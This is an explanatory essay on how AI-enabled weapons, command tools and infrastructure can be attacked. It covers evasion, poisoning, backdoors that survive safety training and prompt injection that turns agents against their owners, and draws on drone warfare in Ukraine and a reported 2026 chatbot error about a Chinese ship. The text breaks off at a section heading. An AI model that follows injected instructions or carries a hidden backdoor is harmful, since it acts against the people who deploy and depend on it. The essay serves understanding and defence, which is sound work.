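# AI in weapons, military command, finance and infrastructure as a strategic vulnerability

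## What it means to depend on AI, and how such systems can be attacked

Armed forces, markets and utilities now use trained models for some of their observation, judgement and decisions. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Engineers feed it large quantities of pictures, sensor readings or text, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. An AI-enabled system is a weapon, command tool, trading program or control system in which a trained model does part of the work. Its owner depends on it once the job would go badly, or stop, without it. That dependence gives an opponent a reason to attack the system as well as the people who use it.

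Command and control is the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders direct forces. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the part used for nuclear weapons, and it includes the sensors that warn of attack. A decision-support system gathers and ranks information and proposes actions to a human, who decides. These systems date from the 1970s, when they used hand-built decision trees. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes their shift to models trained on data. Power grids and water plants run on operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

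An attack on AI differs from an attack made with AI. Someone who uses a model to break into a power company is attacking with AI, even if the company has none itself. Sulmeyer (2026) addresses this second kind of attack in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, arguing that publicly known cyber operations have mostly stayed tactical, chiefly because human experts are scarce, and that AI will ease the shortage. AI can also fail without being attacked, because its training examples were poor or because the world has changed since it was trained. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) assigns these problems to different disciplines. AI safety covers how systems behave and includes misuse by the people who direct them, while AI security protects the system itself against unauthorised use and tampering.

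The strategic vulnerability considered here is that an opponent could attack AI systems. Accidents are imperfect evidence of it. An attacker might learn to cause the harm that a model has caused by mistake, but an accident proves only that the damage is possible, not that an opponent could get the access needed to repeat it at a chosen time.

### One system from sensor to action

Wood and colleagues complain that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, so it helps to follow a single example. Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell, three US Army researchers writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, use an imaginary system that recognises enemy armoured vehicles.

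To build a model that recognizes vehicles, developers first collect pictures of them in daylight and infrared, from different angles and partly hidden. There are too many pictures for analysts to check every label. The developers train the model on these pictures, testers measure its accuracy, and the army installs it. If the army bought the model from a company, or adapted one that a third party published, that supplier's data and staff are also part of the supply chain.

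A drone's camera or a satellite takes a picture, and a radio link or cable carries it to a computing site, which may be a processor on the drone or a data centre in another country. An AI model there returns a label and a degree of confidence, and other software merges the result with other reports. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, is one such product. According to Wood and colleagues, it combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social-media posts, and runs vision and language models over them. Palantir claims that it also alerts users when conditions they have set occur, and answers questions in plain language. Finally, a person approves a strike, or a weapon acts without human approval. Trading programs and grid controllers also turn incoming data into actions. A trading program reads a news feed and places an order to sell,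 and a grid controller reads meters and opens switches.

An attacker can attack almost any part of this chain. The data layer includes both the training pictures and the scene in front of the camera. The chain also includes the model and the computing layer, which consists of the chips, buildings, electricity and connections the model needs to run.

### The attacks compared

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and access. In a conflict, the two goals that matter most are degrading a system, so that it becomes slower, less accurate or unavailable, and manipulating it, so that it keeps working but produces the output the attacker wants. Owners usually notice degradation and can turn to other means, but they act on manipulated output with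 full confidence. Jamming, spoofing, destruction and withdrawal by a supplier fall largely outside this classification, but they should be considered with these attacks because they threaten the same capability.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Access it takes | Effect | Would the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters what a trained model sees so that it misjudges | Control of the scene, signal or file; knowledge of the model helps | Manipulates | Often not, unless a person or another type of sensor checks |
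| Data poisoning | Corrupts training data so that the model learns something false | Some of the training data | Degrades or manipulates | A general loss of accuracy, yes; errors in a few chosen cases, seldom |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden response that appears only with a chosen trigger | The training data or the model, and later a way to present the trigger | Manipulates | Rarely before the trigger appears |
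| Prompt injection | Places instructions in material a language model reads, which it then follows | Any page, file or message the model will read | Degrades or manipulates | Blank or slow answers, yes; a slanted summary, often not |
| Model theft | Reconstructs a model from its answers, or takes it from equipment | Many queries, or the device itself | Neither; it prepares other attacks | Perhaps, from odd queries or missing equipment |
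| Jamming | Drowns a sensor or radio link in noise | A transmitter within range | Degrades | Usually at once |
| Spoofing | Sends a false signal that imitates a true one | A transmitter within range and knowledge of the signal | Manipulates | Only if other sources disagree |
| Physical destruction | Wrecks sensors, cables, power supplies or computing sites | Weapons or saboteurs that can reach them | Degrades | At once |
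| Withdrawal by a supplier | Ends or restricts access to a model, data or computing | Control of the supplier, or legal power over it | Degrades | At once |

Researchers have long studied evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. An attacker who knows the model completely can calculate which small changes to an image will have this effect. An attacker without that knowledge can submit trial inputs and observe the results, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques usually need fewer than 1,000 trials. That figure applies to a model that answers every query, as a commercial online service does. An army can't run that many trials on an enemy drone and see what it reports. A military attacker would more likely train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and rely on the fact that different models often make the same mistakes.

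A physical disguise must also keep working as distance, angle and light change. Researchers have achieved this with black and white stickers on road signs, and the battlefield equivalents are camouflage and decoys built to fool cameras. Attackers may not even need mathematics. Researchers identified 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple cropping, masking and blurring.

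Data poisoning happens earlier and requires the attacker to reach the training data, which is why Vassilev and colleagues consider it difficult to mount in the real world. Their documented cases involve systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within 24 hours in 2016. Detectors that guard industrial plants can be vulnerable in a similar way, because operators often retrain them on fresh readings as the equipment drifts. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during that period can teach the detector to ignore a later attack. Developers of large language models gather text from the open web, where anyone can publish. The 250-document experiment concerns this kind of poisoning.

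An army can also corrupt an opponent's training data without breaking into any system, by changing how its own vehicles look in photographs. In the Modern War Institute's example, the army paints red stars on vehicles that it thinks are under observation, and the opponent's model learns to associate red stars with enemy armour. In wartime the army sends its tanks out without the stars, and it can paint stars on civilian vehicles to draw fire. This would probably fail if the model's developers also had pictures taken before the vehicles were painted.

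Attackers usually create a backdoor by poisoning the training data so that a trigger changes the model's output. For example, an attacker can add a small patch to some of the training images and give them all the same false label. The model then performs normally until an image contains the patch, so it passes ordinary tests, which have no patched images. Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that survived further training by a new owner, including training meant to make the model safer. A ministry that builds on somebody else's model therefore risks inheriting a backdoor that its own training may not remove.

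Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The model can therefore mistake a sentence hidden in an email or web page for an instruction and follow it. Researchers have used such sentences to make models suppress sources, write false summaries, forward private mail and waste time on pointless tasks. The danger is greater with agents, which are language models that use tools and take actions, because an attacker who hijacks one gains whatever powers its owner gave it.

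An enemy that steals a model can use it to practise later attacks. A model cannot be recovered exactly from its answers, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but a rough copy is good enough for practice, and a captured drone may contain the original. In a related attack, called inference, the enemy works out what was in the training data. The enemy could learn, for instance, that the other side already has pictures of the enemy's own secret weapon.

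The remaining attacks require no understanding of machine learning. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, treats dominance of the electromagnetic spectrum, where jamming and spoofing take place, as a condition of victory. The 2026 strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf are an example of physical destruction. Withdrawal of a service may not require an enemy, since an ally's government or a company's lawyers can cause it. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, urge the European Union to reduce its strategic dependence on the most advanced American models. A supplier could also keep the service running but alter the model, a form of manipulation that would be much harder to detect.

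### How this differs from ordinary hacking

In an ordinary break-in, the attacker exploits a coding error, a stolen password or a careless setting, and the defender responds by finding and correcting the mistake. AI-enabled systems are open to these attacks too. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, points out that ransomware and floods of bogus traffic threaten them as they do any computer. Evasion doesn't require such a mistake. The camera works and the software runs exactly as its programmers wrote it, but the system gives a wrong answer because the attacker designed the input to mislead it.

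Prompt injection is the attack on AI that most resembles a classic software flaw. Vassilev and colleagues compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to keep data and commands apart in databases, but nobody has found an equally dependable way to do so in language models. The advice is therefore to design systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed, and to limit what the model can reach.

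A learned fault is even harder to find, because what a model has learned is stored in an enormous set of numbers that mean little individually. An inspector cannot search the code for the line that exempts tanks without red stars. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Published defences against evasion also have a poor record. One team of researchers got round 13 of them, and another bypassed 10 detection methods. Defences that have held up better reduce accuracy or take more computing time. Cryptographers can often prove that a cipher is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proof exists for the learning algorithms in wide use.

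Kunertova nevertheless argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, only more room for human error and miscalculation. This is right about attackers' aims. Armies have always hidden and lied, and the Modern War Institute article itself likens poisoning to the phantom army the Allies invented before the Normandy landings. The argument is less convincing about how quickly a weakness can be fixed. An intelligence officer who hears of a trick can allow for it the same day, but a model needs new data, retraining and fresh tests, and until then the same trick will work on every copy.

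### When a technical weakness becomes a strategic one

A recogniser that misses one tank is a tactical problem, but the damage a fault can do grows with an organisation's dependence on the system. The measure of dependence is the gap between how well the organisation works with the system and how well it works without it. When its system fails, a supply depot that can go back to telephones and paper loses some efficiency, but one that has dismissed the clerks who knew the paper system can leave units without ammunition. Saltini wants armed forces to keep the ability to revert to manual control, but skills fade when nobody uses them. A fallback mode, meaning a way to keep working at lower performance when the AI is lost or distrusted, is therefore of little use unless people rehearse it.

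Speed makes things worse because it leaves no time for anyone to notice a problem. The usual safeguard is to have a human check the output. Writing in the Australian defence journal The Forge, Shaza Arif accepts that this is one of the most effective safeguards, but notes that it gives up some of the speed for which commanders adopt decision support. That delay is acceptable for a logistics plan that can wait an hour for review, but not for defence against incoming missiles. Human reviewers may also fail to check properly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

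Many organisations may also rely on the same model, data source or supplier, so that one fault affects them all. This is common with language models, since developers build a wide range of applications on a small number of general-purpose ones. Buying from different suppliers protects less than it seems to, because an input that fools one model often fools models trained by other teams. The Forge article therefore recommends using independent types of sensor, because paint that deceives a camera does not affect a microphone. Computing infrastructure is shared as well. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry by the American research organisation, notes that civilians own much of the infrastructure that military command now runs on, and that defence ministries do not directly control it.

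These conditions matter most where they affect strategic stability, in which no state gains by striking first or escalating in a crisis. A government that believes it could win by striking first has a motive to do so, even if it is wrong. *Deterring or Spiralling* (2025), from the Hague research institute HCSS, describes the pressure on a state that fears such a strike, which may feel that it must use its weapons before it loses them.

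A second study for the same ministry, RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, connects this with attacks on AI. Its findings come from five scenarios, so they describe what could happen, not how often it does. The study finds that even the perceived vulnerability of AI systems makes a country's defence less credible to both allies and opponents. It also finds that attacks on AI may favour the offence. This may be because, as Saltini argues, an attack often takes less skill and money than the system it defeats. That applies more to evasion and prompt injection than to poisoning, because access to the training data is still hard to get.

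RAND also finds that a victim may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction. If a surveillance system goes wrong during a crisis, its owner may blame an opponent who did nothing, or dismiss a real attack as a bug. Conventional and nuclear forces sometimes share command systems, so an attack meant for the conventional side could reach nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by accident. Saltini describes how corrupted surveillance feeds could carry a false picture of an imminent attack into a nuclear command system that contains no AI, so keeping AI out of NC3 would not be enough.

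## Weapons that recognise targets by camera: camouflage, decoys and jamming

Ukraine and Russia fight with large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio. If an opponent jams the signal, the pilot loses control, often just before impact. Drone makers responded by adding an onboard computer that can finish the flight without the pilot. This makes jamming less useful, but the opponent can now attack the image the computer relies on.

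### Why jamming led to recognition on board

The gain from onboard guidance appears to be large. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers. It gives a success rate of around 10 to 20% for drones under constant manual control and around 70 to 80% for drones that navigate for themselves. Units could often achieve their aim with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The people interviewed have reasons to be optimistic, and Ukrainian forces accept a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. But an army short of soldiers would want the technology even if the true gain were half as large.

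The most common version is called target lock. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, explains it in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator marks a target in the video, and software follows it from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. The drone keeps going if Russian jamming cuts the satellite navigation, the video or the command link during the last seconds. Target lock also helps when there is no jamming. For example, the Hornet attack drone communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose the connection in a steep dive.

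Automatic target recognition is harder than target lock, because the model has to pick out a vehicle from the background rather than follow something a person has already chosen. CSIS reports that its range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in good conditions. Onboard software can also replace satellite navigation. According to the Ukrainian ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the software works out where the drone is by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite pictures.

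Armies were slow to field this technology. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, in a year when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither side was using AI drones at scale. It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw" and said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ranges CSIS heard about.

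Use then grew quickly. According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI targeting arrived on a large scale on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units already use a drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres, though "dozens of units" is a vague measure. In *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (2026), the drone's maker, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said Ukraine would build over 7 million FPV drones in 2026.

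Interceptor drones also use AI to attack other drones, though on a smaller scale. The manufacturer SkyFall told Varenikova (*Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*) that its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted attacks on Russia's Shahed-type drones since November, out of thousands of interceptions.

With most of these weapons, a person still picks the target. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls this "task-level autonomy". One possible exception is a Russian drone that, according to the Institute for the Study of War, flies in test groups of two to six, reportedly selects its own targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike.

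Both armies also had a way to avoid jamming without AI. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable that carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both sides turned to them while machine vision was still unreliable. Wire-guided weapons are decades old, but jamming doesn't affect them, and a person watches the target until the end. Once a drone that relies on its own camera loses its link, nobody supervises it, so an opponent who can't jam it may still be able to mislead it.

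### Evasion as an optimisation

Researchers treat an evasion attack, in which an altered input misleads a model, as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be a picture, written as a list of pixel brightnesses from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let *y* be its correct label. *L* measures the model's error. The attacker looks for the change *d* that does the following:

maximise *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*), where no pixel changes by more than *ε*

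The limit *ε* keeps the change small, usually so that a person looking at the picture would notice nothing.

A simple model shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a tank if the total is above zero. A certain picture of a tank scores 0.3, so the model recognises it.

The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.05. Darkening every pixel that has a positive weight and brightening every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full 0.05, lowers the score the most. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but all 1,000 together lower it by 0.5, from 0.3 to −0.2, and the model no longer reports a tank.

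Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. Some pixels would raise it and others would lower it, so the total change would typically be about 0.016 (0.0005 times the square root of 1,000), roughly a twentieth of the margin. Engineers could therefore test this model on thousands of grainy pictures and conclude that it was reliable. The gap is wider for larger pictures, because the worst-case change grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the random change grows only with the square root of that number.

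Modern image models are neural networks, which are not linear, so an attacker can't read off their weights in this way. The attacker instead calculates the gradient, which lists how much the error would rise for a slight change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method then moves every pixel by *ε* in whichever direction raises the error. This is the same procedure as in the example, except that the gradient is accurate only for small changes.

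This calculation requires a model, and an enemy's model is normally secret. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the American institute RAND, measured how much this secrecy protects a model. The researchers trained a simple network that correctly classified 73% of a standard set of small pictures. With full knowledge of the network, their attack cut this to 8%. When they used either the training data or the design, but not both, accuracy fell to about 15%. When they used neither and had to build a substitute model from other pictures, it still fell to 18%.

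Zhang and colleagues warn that other models may give different results, but in this case keeping the model secret reduced the attack's effect by only 10 percentage points. The attacker still had to collect and label pictures and train a network, which takes time and skilled people.

### Why printed patterns are harder

All of those attacks were digital, meaning the attacker could set the value of every pixel. An army cannot normally do this to an enemy's camera without first breaking into the enemy's network, and Zhang and colleagues note that it could launch more destructive attacks from there. But an army can paint or cover its own vehicles.

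A painted pattern covers only part of the picture, so each pixel it covers has to change more. In the linear example, a patch of 100 pixels would have to change each one by over 0.3 to overcome the margin. These patches therefore tend to be garish, which attracts attention if a person is watching but need not matter otherwise.

Distance is a greater problem. The patch causes errors through a specific arrangement of lighter and darker squares. From twice as far away, each camera pixel covers four squares instead of one, and if two are lighter and two are darker, the changes cancel out. Viewing angle distorts the arrangement, and sun, shadow, dust and the limited colours of ink alter how light or dark the squares appear. The attacker can search for a pattern that raises the model's average error across many simulated views, but it will usually be less effective from any one view than a pattern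 designed for that view alone.

Zuxuan Wu and Tom Goldstein designed a sweater with a swirling print to make detection software overlook its wearer. Dakota Digital Academy says the sweater generally doesn't work against surveillance outside a controlled setting.

### What RAND tested

Zhang and colleagues tried the same thing with a Jeep. They drove it around a remote site of desert and dense foliage, with patches on the Jeep or on the ground along its route, while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They then ran three detection models on the video. The team had designed the patches with complete knowledge of those models, which favoured the attacker.

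When the researchers added the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero in all three models. The printed patches had much less effect. From a height of around 100 feet, the software located the Jeep inaccurately and sometimes marked one vehicle as two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could not resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared. Zhang and colleagues estimate that defeating surveillance from a realistic distance would require patches at least the size of football fields, which is impractical for anything that moves.

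They also argue that even if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, the software would still spot the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds (one frame in a hundred at 30 frames a second), often enough to track it. This calculation seems too favourable to the software, because it assumes that detections are evenly spaced. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle might go undetected for much longer.

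The other two tests concerned radar and speech. In a simulation, the team placed metal reflectors a foot wide, which show up as bright spots on radar, on top of military vehicles. A standard score for correct detections fell from 57% to 32%, but retraining the model on pictures with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. An analyst can also use the bright spots to see where to look. In the speech test, an elaborate attack reduced a program's success at identifying speakers from 82% to 70%, while ordinary static cut it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The two crude methods worked better and required no knowledge of the model, although they were easier to detect.

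Zhang and colleagues concluded from this that attacks designed to hide objects threaten the US military less than academic papers imply, because they are hard to design and deliver, and older tricks are often cheaper and more effective. Their results support the claim that the attacks are hard to deliver more strongly than the claim that they are hard to design, since the attacker without inside knowledge did nearly as well as the one with it, at least against a simple digital classifier.

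Zhang and colleagues' conclusion also assumes a surveillance aircraft watching from far away, whereas an FPV drone flies right up to its target. A pattern that is a blur at 400 feet becomes sharp in the last 100 feet, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses in about a second. That may be too late to save the vehicle, because the drone is already pointing at it. Still, the objection about football fields does not apply at that range, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a drone that steers by what its camera detects.

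Later work has not settled how dangerous academic attacks are. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) repeats that they may fail in real conditions, and adds that an attacker with access to the computers will often find it more practical to attack the software around the model. The National Academies, in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), similarly call strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, such attacks. But cyber defence does not prevent physical deception, since a camouflage net over a vehicle can deceive a camera without access to a computer.

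DARPA, the US military's research agency, is more cautious than RAND. On the page for its *SABER* test programme, it accepts that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, but concludes that the risks remain "largely unknown". DARPA's reading is better, because RAND's own flight test involved one Jeep, one site and three models, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge many real-world examples in which patches fooled camera-based recognition.

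SABER is meant to provide that missing evidence. It will assemble a red team, a group that plays the attacker to find weaknesses, and have it attack ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says the open question is how an opponent could combine different attacks to do real harm. The work is planned in four stages over 24 months and should run into 2027, since proposals were due in May 2025.

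The design corrects two shortcomings of the earlier experiments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about the target, which should show how much secrecy protects a real system. The team must also consider several sensors at once. The ground test vehicle has cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the aircraft has an ordinary camera and a thermal one.

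### Decoys, camouflage and false positions in Ukraine

Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work, so their negative result doesn't cover decoys. A decoy needs to work only once, when the weapon commits to a target, whereas a hidden vehicle has to stay hidden in nearly every frame, from every side, for as long as anyone is looking. A decoy also doesn't need a special pattern, because if it looks enough like a tank to a person, the model may classify it as one too. Against surveillance, a large number of decoys would waste the time of the people checking detections, until they began to ignore the system.

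The evidence from Ukraine is mixed. CSIS credits recognition software with countering decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but also lists camouflaged and fast-moving targets among the problems that have slowed wider use. CSIS also warns that models need constant new data as opponents improve their disguises. Armies can exploit an out-of-date model with ordinary paint. Modern War Institute researchers give the example of an army that changes its tanks from desert to woodland camouflage because the enemy trained its model on desert tanks.

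The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. No deception is known to have been involved, and the clip doesn't show why the drone turned. Other footage showed Lancets striking artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed them going after camouflaged targets. If debris can draw a drone away from its target, defenders have good reason to try using it as a decoy.

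An opponent could also learn what a weapon looks for by watching what it attacks. Researchers at the Modern War Institute suggest sending out different types of vehicle and noting which ones provoke a response. This would be slow and costly, but an army in a long war learns some of this anyway from seeing which of its vehicles the enemy's drones hit and which they pass over.

Attackers can also spoof satellite navigation by sending a drone false positioning signals. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an attack that makes a drone register a much higher altitude than its real one, so that it destroys itself, presumably by descending into the ground. To counter spoofing, KrattWorks's Ghost Dragon reconnaissance drone can switch between the American, European, Chinese and Russian satellite systems, and its software compares the satellite position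 with readings from the drone's own sensors. The drone can also navigate by landmarks that its camera detects.

Spoofing feeds false positions to a drone's satellite navigation receiver, so it would work even on a drone with no AI. But it gives drone makers another reason to rely on the camera, which can fail when snow, flooding or bombardment makes the ground look different from the satellite pictures stored on board, or when fog hides the ground.

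### KataGo and the worst case

A model can be extremely good on average and still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit repeatedly. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is a clear example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it, and that program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

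The attacking program won by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudged, leading it to make serious blunders, rather than by playing Go well. The same method beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help.

This resembles the difference between random noise and the worst direction in the linear example. Ordinary opponents try to play well, so their games rarely reach the positions in which KataGo goes wrong, and its results against them did not reveal the weakness. The attacking program searched for those positions. Likewise, a weapon's success rate on the test range measures its performance on the scenes the testers chose, and an enemy will look for other scenes in which it fails.

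An obvious defence is to train the program on the attack. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained this way. Their result bears on military AI, where Zhang and colleagues argue that once an army notices an attack, it can often update its model easily against that particular example. They did this successfully with the radar reflectors, but they didn't then look for a new trick that would beat the retrained model, as a determined enemy would. An army might fix each known example quickly and still be vulnerable to the next one.

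The 97% win rate in the Go experiment can't be used to estimate the odds of deceiving a weapon, because the attackers had advantages that an army usually lacks. Wang and colleagues could play as many games as they liked against KataGo. They made every second move, and each move reached the program exactly as they had chosen it. An army can rarely test its ideas on an enemy's drone. It controls only part of what the drone's camera records, and bad light or an awkward angle can change how that part appears.

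The way the trick spread may carry over to weapons. A program trained against KataGo found it, but a person who had learned the method could use it unaided. If a laboratory found a way of parking or covering vehicles that confused a common recognition model, ordinary soldiers might be able to apply it.

### Defences and what they cost

The most promising protection is still to combine independent types of sensor. A painted plywood tank that fools a camera, for example, doesn't give off the heat of a running engine. Extra sensors cost money, add weight and use power, and the limits on all three are tight for small drones that armies expect to lose. It is also hard to decide what the weapon should do when its sensors disagree.

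Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, but in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, at least six times. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the car did not predict that she would cross its path. They argue that a majority vote among the sensors would not have helped, because two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly. They recommend software that keeps tracking an object when its label changes.

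A cheaper option uses a single camera but analyses each picture at several sizes. A patch that fools the system at one size is very unlikely to fool it at all of them. This method needs more computing power, but Ukrainian manufacturers rely on small, inexpensive chips.

Changes to the model itself have worked less well. Zhang and colleagues split the training data to make three separate models, so that an army could replace one if its details leaked. Each model had less data to learn from, and accuracy under attack was 10 to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way made attacks much less effective, but it reduced the model's accuracy by about 20% even when nobody was attacking. Training on known attacks requires examples of those attacks, and it may leave the underlying weakness in place, as it did with KataGo.

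Ukrainian firms rely more on speed. According to CSIS, developers train small models on small datasets and can update them quickly as the battlefield changes. The firms also encrypt the onboard software so that Russian engineers who recover a drone can't easily extract the model. But many developers start from open-source vision models, which Russian engineers can download and use to build a substitute. Dozens of companies also train their interceptors on the same collection of Shahed videos, according to Varenikova. Their models could therefore have the same blind spots. The videos would also be an attractive target for an enemy who wanted to poison the training data.

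Human confirmation works well against some deceptions but hardly at all against others. In the surveillance system that Zhang and colleagues imagined, people reviewed only what the software had flagged, so they could catch a decoy but would never see a tank that the model had missed. On an attack drone with target lock, the person approves the target before the software takes over. If the software then switches to a pile of debris and jamming has cut the link, the operator cannot correct it. Requiring approval up to the moment of impact would close this gap, but the drone would then need either a radio link, which jamming can break, or a trailing cable.

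Armies can also limit the area and time in which a weapon may search for targets on its own. An expert in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, argues that an operator should first guide the drone to the target area. A drone that flies 200 kilometres alone might develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians, and a strike on the wrong country's forces could widen the war. A drone that flies itself for only the last 500 metres has far fewer opportunities to go wrong. But the operator must stay in contact with it until then, so a tighter limit on the drone's independence exposes more of the flight to jamming. The Institute for the Study of War cites the head of one Ukrainian manufacturer, who said in 2024 that it was hard to stay connected to drones after launch because Russia had placed its jammers along the front line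 rather than near the targets.

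## Decision support in command: the false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

A decision-support system can mislead a whole command because staff pass its output from office to office as information that others act on, whereas recognition software on a drone misjudges one target at a time. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's mistake almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

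### The episode and what remains unconfirmed

CNN first reported the incident on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Citing four unnamed sources, CNN described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

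According to a retelling by Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and produced a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the error and stopped the operation.

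According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), only two of the four sources described armed personnel preparing to board. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and a boarding might have ended in a diplomatic quarrel instead. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none, and China demanded an apology. That error did not involve a chatbot, and nobody fired a shot. But China had agreed to the inspection, whereas in 2026 armed Americans would have boarded the ship during a war.

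CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not give the ship's destination either. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, so there is no official account to compare with the sources' version.

Nobody has identified the chatbot. According to most retellings, it drew on signals intelligence in government databases. If so, it was connected to classified systems, which ordinary commercial chatbots are not. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says instead that the analyst entered the classified material. That could be done with a commercial product, though it would be a serious security breach. Whether the chatbot was a government tool or a commercial one may matter little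 for its accuracy, since a former senior official quoted by Hindustan Times described the government's own tools as mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. A language model writes by predicting likely text, which does not reliably separate what its sources contain from what merely sounds right. The chatbot may have invented a detail, which anyone who checked the manifest could have caught. Or it may have given the most alarming reading to a real but ambiguous entry, such as a valve with both civilian and nuclear uses. A reviewer would have needed technical knowledge of the item to catch that error.

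Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked within days for investigations. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they want inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the records. No inspector general appears to have announced an inquiry since. Even if one does, the public may learn little from it, because the findings could be classified. A document from the DoD Office of Inspector General lists a classified evaluation, dated February 2026, of how the US agency for satellite imagery had adopted the Maven targeting software.

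### Where the checks failed

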